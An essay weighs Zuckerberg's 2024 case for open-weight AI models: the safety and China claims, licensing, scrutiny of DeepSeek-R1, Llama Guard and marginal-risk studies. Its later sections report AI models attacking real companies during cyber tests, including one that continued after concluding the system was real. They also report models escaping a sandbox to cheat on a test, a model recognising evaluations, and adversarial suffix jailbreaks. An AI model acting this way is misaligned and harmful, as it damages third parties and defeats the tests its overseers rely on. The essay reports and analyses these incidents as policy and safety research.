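# Meta's 2024 Case for Open AI Models: Were They Safer, and Did They Counter China?

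## What Zuckerberg's 2024 letter claimed

On 23 July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published an open letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". On the same day Meta released its largest language model, Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download for free. Zuckerberg used the letter to explain that choice to software developers and to argue against people in government who wanted to limit such releases. He claimed that AI models anyone can download are safer than models a company keeps to itself. He also claimed that closing American models would not stop China and would only handicap the United States and its allies. Chinese companies now publish the strongest downloadable models and Meta keeps its own best model closed, which complicates both claims.

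In 2024 Meta put the files for its Llama models online, which was unusual among the leading American developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sold access to their models through websites and programming interfaces. As Billy Perrigo explained in Time that week, this let them protect their intellectual property, watch how people used the models and shut out bad actors. Meta gave up that control over Llama by releasing the files.

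### Open and closed models

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion words and word pieces, much of that text from the web. In post-training, Meta taught it to follow instructions and added most of its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Meta released the 405B model in two versions, one from before post-training and one from after.

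An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's products or a paid interface. Meta usually says "open-source AI" where "open-weight" would be more precise.

Fine-tuning, a technique that comes up throughout the debate, is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes how it behaves. Meta gave the example of a Llama model that developers had fine-tuned to help guide clinical decisions. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it. IBM's *Meta releases new Llama 3.1 models, including highly anticipated 405B parameter variant* notes that many developers of closed models allowed fine-tuning only case by case, only on older or smaller models, or not at all.

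Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. According to IBM, Alpaca and Vicuna, two influential models built on Llama, learned this way from text generated by larger GPT models. Distillation needs only outputs, so a closed model can also serve as the teacher, with or without its owner's consent. Zuckerberg expected developers to use the 405B model largely as a teacher and a starting point for smaller models. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* that hosting it took extremely high-end hardware, and that most developers would rent access from one of the 25 companies that had agreed to offer it.

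Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called the 405B model the first "frontier-level" open-source model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and in July 2024 the models to compare it with were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Llama Team's own tests, the 405B model scored 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, against 74.0 for GPT-4o and 77.0 for Claude. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 51.1 against 53.6 and 59.4. It was slightly ahead of both on school mathematics. The team described the result as close to the state of the art. On release day, Nathan Lambert's *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta’s AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem*, published in Interconnects, rated it roughly comparable to GPT-4o and the slightly older Claude 3.

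### The quarrel over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source software, which requires, among other things, that a licence not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. When Meta applied the label to Llama 2 in 2023, the organisation objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

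The objection was about the new model's licence terms. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users on the release date to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Anyone who used Llama or its outputs to build and distribute another model had to begin that model's name with "Llama". An attached policy banned many uses, including military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure. Nothing in the downloaded files enforces these contract terms.

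Meta did drop one restriction from its previous licence, a ban on using Llama to improve other language models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) records the deletion in its clause-by-clause comparison. The ban would have prohibited much of the distillation that Zuckerberg was advertising.

Critics also complained that Meta withheld the training data, though it published the weights, code for running the models and a long technical paper. The Open Source Initiative later wrote a stricter standard for AI that also requires information about that data. But it held in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences failed even without the stricter standard, because they limit who can use the models and for what. LWN (2024), a news site for Linux developers, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but granted that the model was more open than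 many alternatives.

The name matters to the argument because Zuckerberg took his main precedent from open-source software. He began the letter with Unix, an operating system that big technology companies once sold in their own closed versions. Linux, whose code anyone may read and change, started as the cheaper and more flexible option and eventually became the industry standard. Zuckerberg expected AI to "develop in a similar way", as quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review.

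### The argument, premise by premise

Part of the letter is a sales pitch to developers about cost, privacy and not depending on a single supplier, which few people disputed. The contested part, about safety, China and Meta's motives, has seven premises.

1. Harm from AI is either unintentional or intentional. Unintentional harm occurs when the people running a system did not mean it to do damage. A model might give bad health advice or, in the more futuristic cases Zuckerberg mentioned, copy itself or pursue a goal to humanity's cost. Intentional harm occurs when someone uses a model in order to do damage. Zuckerberg placed the majority of people's concerns, including most of the catastrophic scenarios, under unintentional harm.

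2. The scrutiny claim: open models should be significantly safer against unintentional harm, because they are more transparent and many people can inspect and test them. Zuckerberg's evidence was the history of open-source software, which in his view has been more secure for this reason.

3. The search-engine comparison: models learn from information that is already on the internet. Anyone weighing the danger of a model should therefore start by asking whether it can facilitate more harm than what a person can quickly find through Google.

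4. The balance-of-power claim: at some point individuals may be able to use AI to devise entirely new harms. It will then be better if AI is everywhere, so that large actors can check small ones, much as Meta's stronger systems catch cruder ones on its social networks. This works "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models", because governments and institutions will have more computing power than the people they need to stop.

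5. The access claim: closing American models would not keep them from China. America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent the theft. A world of closed models would probably leave the best ones with a few big companies and hostile governments, while startups, universities and small businesses went without.

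6. The leadership claim: the American advantage is decentralised and open innovation, and confining the country to closed development raises the chance that it does not lead at all. The better strategy is a strong open ecosystem, with the leading companies working closely with the US government and its allies so that they are first to benefit from each advance.

7. The business-model premise: Meta does not sell access to its models. Giving them away therefore does not undercut its revenue or its ability to pay for research, as it would for a closed developer. Zuckerberg added that this difference helps to explain why several closed developers lobby governments against open source.

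### How the premises hang together

The rest of the safety case divides into claims about unintentional harm and claims about intentional harm. The scrutiny claim deals only with unintentional harm, so whether it is true doesn't depend on how much released models help criminals.

Zuckerberg argued that releasing a model adds little danger of deliberate misuse by individuals so long as it gives a would-be attacker little that a search would not. In that case, it hardly matters who has more computing power. He accepted that models might later help people do things they could not otherwise have worked out. His argument would then depend entirely on the balance of power, with defenders using their greater computing power to stop attackers. For that to work, defenders need models about as good as the attackers', and their extra computing power has to produce successful defence in whatever field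 the attack comes. The only worked example Zuckerberg gave was Meta's experience of policing social networks.

The balance-of-power claim does not extend to China, which has vast computing resources of its own, so Zuckerberg argued separately about states, using the access and leadership claims. If the access claim is right, closing models adds little security, but that does not show that opening them helps the United States. The leadership claim is meant to show this. It could hold even if American companies could secure their weights perfectly, provided that openness speeds up American developers more than it speeds up their rivals. Zuckerberg concluded that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage" America and its allies. The first half of that statement depends on the access claim, and the second half depends on the leadership claim.

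The business-model premise addresses whether Meta will keep giving its models away, a practical worry for any developer considering building on Llama. It doesn't directly support the safety case or the China case, but the benefits Zuckerberg described depend on a steady supply of free models near the frontier. He expected that supply to continue mostly because it served Meta's interests. Meta had no model sales to lose. It also resented Apple's rules and fees for iPhone apps, which had long constrained its products, and it did not want to build its next products on a rival's closed AI. If those interests changed, open models might still be safer and good for America, but someone other than Meta would have to provide them.

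Zuckerberg's overall conclusion was that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". A reader who accepted the scrutiny claim but rejected the balance-of-power claim would expect open models to cause fewer accidents but allow more misuse. The letter contains no method for weighing the two.

### What the letter predicted

Two of the forecasts are specific enough to check. In one, Zuckerberg wrote that "starting next year" (2025), Meta expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, which would have put them ahead of closed models as well as open ones. In January 2025 he still told investors that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead", in remarks that Willison collected on his weblog. A few months later, an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him why one of the first Llama 4 models ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models.

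He also predicted that the Llama 3.1 release would be an inflection point, after which most developers would begin to use mainly open models, and that this trend would only grow. He did not specify which company's or country's open models they would use, so a developer who left OpenAI for a Chinese open model would count towards the forecast as much as one who chose Llama.

Zuckerberg also predicted, without giving a date, that governments would conclude that supporting open source was in their interest because it would make the world more prosperous and safer.

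### The reaction that week

Elon Musk, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and many venture capitalists praised the letter. Their concerns were political as well as technical. Time reported that two bills, California's SB 1047 and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, would have limited the kinds of models that companies like Meta could release, and that many of the letter's admirers had spent the preceding weeks campaigning against such rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already called on developers to report projects above a certain threshold of computing power and to test them for safety. Some advocates of open models thought the order laid the groundwork for an effective ban, which would leave a small cartel in charge of AI. According to Platformer, they included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime member of Meta's board.

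Critics disputed specific premises. Andrea Miotti, executive director of the campaign group Control AI, rejected the balance-of-power claim, arguing that attack and defence are not symmetrical. Miotti told Time that an attacker needs to get lucky only once while a defender must get lucky every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Miotti also criticised the access claim, saying Zuckerberg had admitted that hostile states could easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, questioned whether the large actors Zuckerberg trusted deserved that trust. Chaudhry expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama for their own purposes, and thought that countries with young institutions and few resources would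 suffer most from AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation.

In Platformer, Newton found the scrutiny claim and the search-engine comparison sound enough for models that did little more than regurgitate their training data. He was less sure the arguments would hold once open models could reason, scheme and carry out complex plans. He added that Meta, unlike rivals with closed models, would have no obvious way to shut down a model after release.

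Commentators also discussed Meta's motives. Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* thought Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the field. Newton pointed out that Meta could also thwart OpenAI by giving away what it sold. Analysts cited in the Columbia Journalism Review offered a less hostile explanation, saying that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could run AI on their own cloud services and sell it cheaply, while Meta had no such service and needed partners to host Llama.

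### A condition from earlier in the year

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In January 2024, when he announced that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, he wrote that the company would "open source it responsibly", VentureBeat reported. He was more explicit in April, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was strongly inclined towards openness but had not committed Meta to releasing every model. He said Meta would not release a model if its capabilities changed qualitatively and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it".

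The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg declined to name a specific behaviour and said it would depend on whether Meta could mitigate the problem after it appeared. Patel objected that people who have the weights can fine-tune the mitigations away. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that people acting in bad faith would try. He then raised a danger that kept him up at night and that he thought others neglected: an untrustworthy company or hostile government with an AI far stronger than anyone else's. He thought widely shared AI was probably the best protection against it. When Patel asked whether the same reasoning covered biological weapons, Zuckerberg said he did not know that it did. He mentioned keeping certain knowledge out of a model's training as one partial remedy.

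In the July letter, Zuckerberg described Meta's testing before release but did not repeat the condition. He returned to it a year later in an essay on what he called personal superintelligence. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that he now cited the risks of more advanced AI as a reason for Meta to be careful about which models it opened. In April 2026, the company kept a new model, Muse Spark, closed.

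## Whether public scrutiny makes AI models safer

Zuckerberg's argument about unintentional harm relies on a comparison with open-source software such as Linux. In 2024 he cited transparency and wide scrutiny but said little else about how openness makes software safer. He was more specific in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on 10 August 2026. He wrote that open systems have proven more secure because more people can find vulnerabilities, harden the systems and easily upgrade to the latest version. For software to get safer this way, somebody must read the code, find a flaw and write a fix, and users must then install it.

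Openness does not guarantee even the first two. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. But once researchers found it, programmers could identify the faulty lines, correct them and release a new version. The comparison with AI depends on how far flaws in a model's weights can be found and fixed in the same way.

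### Reading and testing

If a program fails to check a password, a reviewer can find the place in the source code where the check should be. A model's weights have no equivalent place to look, and nobody can tell by reading Llama's 405 billion numbers what the model will do when someone asks it for medical advice. Because Meta withheld the training data, outsiders also can't trace a bad behavior back to the text that caused it.

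People who have a model's weights can still do things that customers of a closed model can't, such as run it without the developer's permission or filters, keep one version fixed so that others can repeat a test, and measure what happens inside it as it processes a prompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a method that requires this access. They used the weights of Vicuna, a Llama-based model, to calculate which strings of characters, added to a harmful request, would make the model most likely to comply. Many of these strings also worked on closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The research therefore exposed a weakness that open and closed models shared, but it also gave people who wanted to misuse them a way to do so.

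Most outside research on open models consists of running a model many times and counting its mistakes. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights in January 2025. Ten months later, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

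CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the full, 671-billion-weight version of R1 (Apostol, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers*). It ran the downloadable model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website or app could not have produced the result. The researchers compared R1 with other leading models, starting with straightforward requests as a baseline (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). They then added details with no technical bearing on the task, such as where the customer was or who the software was for. They gave each model 30,250 prompts and assessed the resulting code across ten security categories (HealSecurity, *DeepSeek-R1 Makes Code for Prompts With Severe Security Vulnerabilities*).

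In the baseline test, 19 per cent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent, an increase of about eight percentage points. CrowdStrike's headline increase of up to 50 per cent is therefore relative and describes the worst cases.

Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* recounts a PayPal example in which R1 wrote secret values directly into the code and extracted data by an unsafe method. The code was not valid in the programming language R1 was supposed to use, yet R1 described it as secure. Asked for an Android app for members of the Uyghur community, R1 produced one that worked but had no authentication, which left users' data exposed. In 35 per cent of those tests, it stored passwords with weak scrambling or none. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club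 website, the flaws were much less severe. When requests concerned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 planned an answer in its written reasoning and then refused in nearly 45 per cent of cases.

The researchers suggested that training meant to satisfy Chinese content rules had side effects on R1's coding. They did not show that DeepSeek intended these effects, and they could not determine the cause without DeepSeek's training data.

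Open weights made CrowdStrike's research more conclusive and easier to repeat, which modestly supports the claim that public scrutiny makes models safer. Anyone with an account could have sent the same prompts to DeepSeek's paid interface and counted the same errors, but nobody could have told whether the model or a filter around it was responsible, and DeepSeek could have changed the model partway through. CrowdStrike could also read R1's reasoning, whereas several closed developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

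The study also bears on a bolder argument in Meta's August 2026 essay. Meta argued that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal AI agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning those agents with individuals' interests, because people won't adopt agents they do not trust. But people can be wrong to trust a system, however widely it is used. A charity that had asked R1 for the Uyghur app would have received a working app and had no reason to suspect that a fan club got a safer one. CrowdStrike found the difference because it ran thousands of comparisons, which very few users will do.

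### Fixing and installing

Public scrutiny works well for flaws in the ordinary software around a model, much as Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux implies. Oligo Security, a security company, read the code of Llama Stack, Meta's open toolkit for building applications on Llama, and found that it accepted data in a format that could let an attacker run code on the server. Oligo told Meta privately in September 2024, and Meta switched to a safer format the next month. In January 2025 Oligo published the details so that users would know to upgrade.

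Developers usually repair a flaw in a model's weights by fine-tuning, since the weights contain no faulty line of code to correct. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once and can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The only way to check the repair is to test the model again. Models like Llama also have no equivalent of the Linux project's system for accepting corrections from the public. Outsiders can publish an altered copy, but the developer has no obligation to adopt it and often no practical way to merge it into the original.

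Outsiders do sometimes make such repairs. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 without its censorship. It collected about 40,000 prompts on about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and fine-tuned R1 to answer them factually. In February 2025 it released the new model, R1 1776, for anyone to download. This example strongly supports the claim that scrutiny makes models safer, because Perplexity needed neither DeepSeek's help nor its consent. A customer who finds a fault in a closed model can only complain or write a filter. Still, R1 1776 was a separate model, so it helped only people who heard about it and chose to use it. Perplexity was also trying to fix censored answers, not the coding flaw that CrowdStrike reported nine months later.

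Weights compare worst with Linux at the last step. Companies that distribute Linux send out security updates, and many machines install them automatically. A downloaded model file does not update automatically, and the developer usually does not know who has it. Zuckerberg wrote that users of open systems can "easily upgrade", and they can download a replacement, but a company that has fine-tuned the old model must repeat that work on the new one and test everything again. Some won't bother, and the old weights will keep circulating even if the developer has since found flaws in them.

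The developer of a closed model can replace it for every customer at once and change the product around it. In September 2026, Meta strengthened a safety warning on Muse, its AI agent, after a vulnerability that it had initially put at the third-highest level of its severity scale, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). A warning is weaker than a repair, but Meta did not have to persuade users to download it. Customers, however, can't refuse or inspect such changes. A hospital that had carefully tested one version of a closed model might find that the next version answers differently.

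### What outside testers get from closed developers

Closed models also get outside scrutiny. Leading developers give selected testers access that ordinary customers never have, often before release and with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI has described tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute disabled the cyberattack filters to measure what the model could do without them. The testers also gave the model internet access so that it could find tools as a real attacker would.

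Irregular tests models for several of the leading developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that before a release it typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison, usually within about 48 to 72 hours. CrowdStrike had no such deadline when it tested R1, but R1 had already been publicly available for months.

Testing of this kind can produce findings that a developer would rather not have. In 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested Muse Spark for Meta. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, meaning that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than it does in use, which would make every other result harder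 to trust. Meta ran a follow-up analysis and published the finding, so in this case a closed model did receive outside scrutiny.

But the developer chose the tester and decided what to publish. Irregular has said it held back its account of the summer's incidents until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. By contrast, anyone could publish on R1 without waiting for DeepSeek to comment.

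The two kinds of scrutiny differ mainly in timing and independence. Selected testers can catch a problem before anyone relies on the model, and the developer can act on it. Independent researchers with the weights can take as long as they like and publish what they find, but they start after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A developer can arrange both, and Meta did test Llama 3.1 before releasing it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models. Under that plan, models that can't be recalled would get less official testing before release than models their developers can switch off.

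### Llama Guard

Zuckerberg also claimed in the letter that using Llama with safety systems such as Llama Guard would likely be safer and more secure than using closed models. Llama Guard is a smaller language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers can use it to check both users' requests and Llama's answers.

Some evidence supported this. In the Llama Team's tests, the filter reduced violations of Meta's safety rules by 65 per cent on average. The team also judged Llama 3.1 405B with the filter to be at least as safe as two competing systems. However, these were Meta's internal tests, and the team did not name the competitors. In English, using the filter to check both questions and answers also roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests.

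The larger problem is who runs the filter. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, and customers can't remove it. With Llama, whoever hosts the model decides whether to use one. Meta told developers to add safeguards suited to their products, but the model runs without them. If the host leaves out Llama Guard, users have only the refusals that Meta trained into the model, and they don't have those either if the host chose the version from before post-training.

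A small company might drop the filter without any malicious intent, to save on computing or because it kept blocking legitimate questions. Zuckerberg compared Llama in a recommended set-up with closed products as their developers ship them. But a careful host can improve on that set-up. A school, for example, could retrain Llama Guard on its own rules and check what it blocks, which is rarely possible with a closed developer's filter.

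Closed developers also sometimes run their models without filters, particularly to measure dangerous abilities. In the summer of 2026, the public learned how this could go wrong.

### The Meta model that broke into another company

On 5 August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the basic facts in a statement quoted by Reuters, saying the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access. Meta didn't name the victim or describe the damage.

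Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, explained that human error had left open the model's sandbox, the sealed environment in which such tests run, and that the model had not hacked its way out. Some early coverage described this as AI "going rogue", which overstates what happened. In an incident at OpenAI a few weeks earlier, by contrast, models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on a test.

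Irregular has since explained that the fault arose in a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers invented a name for the company, not realising it matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the model this name and the simulated target's internal addresses. In nearly all runs models stayed inside the simulation, but a few targeted the real domain because internet access was on. Irregular said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also said the real site lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily have broken into it.

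*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, gives the fullest record of the same fault. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In four runs, its model Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway.

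Irregular says the disclosures that followed Anthropic's involve the same underlying issue, so Meta's model probably did something similar, but no outsider can confirm this. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta had promised a full retrospective, but the company does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. A letter from US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) gives a fair idea of what remained unknown. She asked Meta when it had first detected the activity, what it had instructed the model to do, whether it had told any federal agency and whether any Meta model had done this before. She requested answers by 7 September.

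The incident closely fits Zuckerberg's definition of unintentional harm, since neither Meta nor Irregular meant to attack anyone. Meta had not released the model's weights, so keeping control of a model doesn't rule out accidents. The incident became public haphazardly, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic found the fault at Irregular, and a reporter's sources revealed Meta's part in it. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report that Willison shared. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, expressed surprise to Osmonbekov at how long the companies took to notice and at the lack of live monitoring.

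All this supports Zuckerberg's general preference for transparency more than it supports releasing weights, because the fault lay in a network setting and an unlucky choice of name. Outsiders could not have found either by studying Muse Spark's weights. They would have needed the test's configuration and the records of what the model did. Anthropic was discussing a review of that kind with METR, an independent testing organisation, which would get all the transcripts but only limited access to the models.

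Developer control also helped once somebody had noticed the problem. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and Irregular disabled the faulty test. Anthropic's publicly available models also have more safeguards, which the company said would have blocked the attacks. If the same models had been open, many more people could have examined how they behave when they mistake a real system for a simulated one. But each of those people would have had to build a secure sandbox, which Irregular failed to do even though it tests models professionally.

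## How much danger released weights add

Researchers had already given a name and a method to the idea behind Zuckerberg's search-engine comparison.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called it marginal risk. They defined it as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Their 25 authors came mostly from universities and non-profits, though one worked at Meta. Put as a sum:

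marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm in the comparison case

Expected harm here means the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. Most of the argument about open models is over what to compare them with.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk from open models. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, works out how much of that threat exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, asks how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states every assumption. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but none of them could show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

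The method's results do not always favour openness. The team judged the added risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person and run them on a phone, and there had already been victims.

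Zuckerberg's test is a simpler version of the same idea. It compares a model only with a search engine, mainly on the information each provides. It works well for a model that answers questions, but less well for one that can carry out an attack itself, which no search engine does.

### How the baseline changes the answer

How much danger a new model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people attempt the same kind of attack. Of these, 5 succeed with a search engine, 12 with the best closed models, whose filters turn most attackers away, and 20 with the open models already on the internet. A developer now wants to release a new open model with which 22 would succeed.

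| Comparison case (all numbers illustrative) | Successes without the new model | Successes with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 5 | 22 | 17 |
| Closed models with filters | 12 | 22 | 10 |
| Open models already released | 20 | 22 | 2 |

By Zuckerberg's test this release is alarming, since it more than quadruples the number of successful attackers. Compared with other open models, it hardly matters. (Two extra successes would still matter a great deal if the attack could start a pandemic.)

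A developer deciding alone can reasonably use the last row, because withholding its own model would not remove the others. This reasoning is weaker for a government, which could have regulated the whole series of releases. In 2024, comparison with a search engine was the more lenient test, because models did not yet help attackers much. As models improve, it becomes the strictest of the three, so developers who compare their models only with other open ones are using an easier test than the one in Zuckerberg's letter.

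Another weakness of the easier test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer's past releases make its future ones look safer. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 successes to what open models already make possible. The first open model raises the number from 5 to 8, four more raise it to 11, 14, 17 and 20, and the new one raises it to 22. All six pass, even though together they add 17 successes.

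In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI warned about their own employer's models. They advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump.

Test results from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, show a similar series. On CVE-Bench, which measures how well models exploit real flaws in web applications, DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scored 26.7. An update that May scored 36.0, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 42.2 in August, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 50.5 in November. Each step was under ten points, yet the best score among these open models nearly doubled in less than a year. The scores don't measure actual attacks, but they show how a rule based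 only on the latest step could miss the trend.

### The studies of 2024

Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta compared it with the open internet. In the cyberattack study reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 62 Meta volunteers, both novices and experts, attempted two simulated hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They had only the internet for the first, and the internet plus the 405B model for the second. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's more detailed paper on its security tests, also concludes that Llama 3 did not appear to raise the success rate of cyberattacks significantly above the rate with the open web alone.

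Meta asked teams of two to spend six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3. Specialists scored the plans, and the teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better.

These studies addressed the right question for July 2024, and they support what Zuckerberg said about the model he was releasing. But they were small. A trial with 62 people can miss a modest effect, and "no significant uplift" means the researchers could not distinguish any benefit from chance. In the hacking study, everyone did the unaided challenge first, so practice should have made the model look more helpful than it was, which makes the negative result somewhat more convincing.

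Other research from the period pointed the same way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews early studies of whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon. One study that reported they might help had about a dozen participants at most and did not compare chatbots with the internet. None of the studies that made that comparison found a significant increase in risk. The review also points out that attackers need more than knowledge, since someone with a good plan still has to get the materials and make the biology work in a laboratory.

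A week after Zuckerberg's letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published the report on open weights that President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for. The agency advised the government not to restrict open models for now, because it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them and stay ready to act, possibly by restricting access to future models. Zuckerberg had predicted that governments would come to support open source, and the report offered early but conditional support.

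### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues thought developers had been measuring the wrong thing when they estimated the danger of open models partly by how often the models refused harmful requests, as Meta did with Llama 3. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a refusal rate describes the model as released, which may be very different from the one a determined attacker uses.

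Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained private versions of the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch.

In biology, the altered model was very good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by a single point on one test and trailed it on the rest. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than an updated DeepSeek R1 with web access.

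The team compared these results with OpenAI's High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss stayed below it too, even after the hostile training. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI judged the added risk small and published the weights.

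The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. Without hints, it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks. Most of its failures had little to do with security: it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. This was reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about its successors. If a model hacks badly because it is bad at long tasks in general, fixing that weakness for ordinary customers will probably also make it better at hacking.

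OpenAI tested its own product and measured only proxies for harm. It also compared a version of gpt-oss trained to be as dangerous as possible with rivals' models that had not been trained that way. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which would bias the test against OpenAI's conclusion. The result is also dated. In July 2025, weeks before the release, OpenAI had started treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology, so the open model was acceptable partly because it was weaker than the company's best.

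### Open models in 2026

A year later, governments were testing open models that could carry out whole attacks. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They described the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

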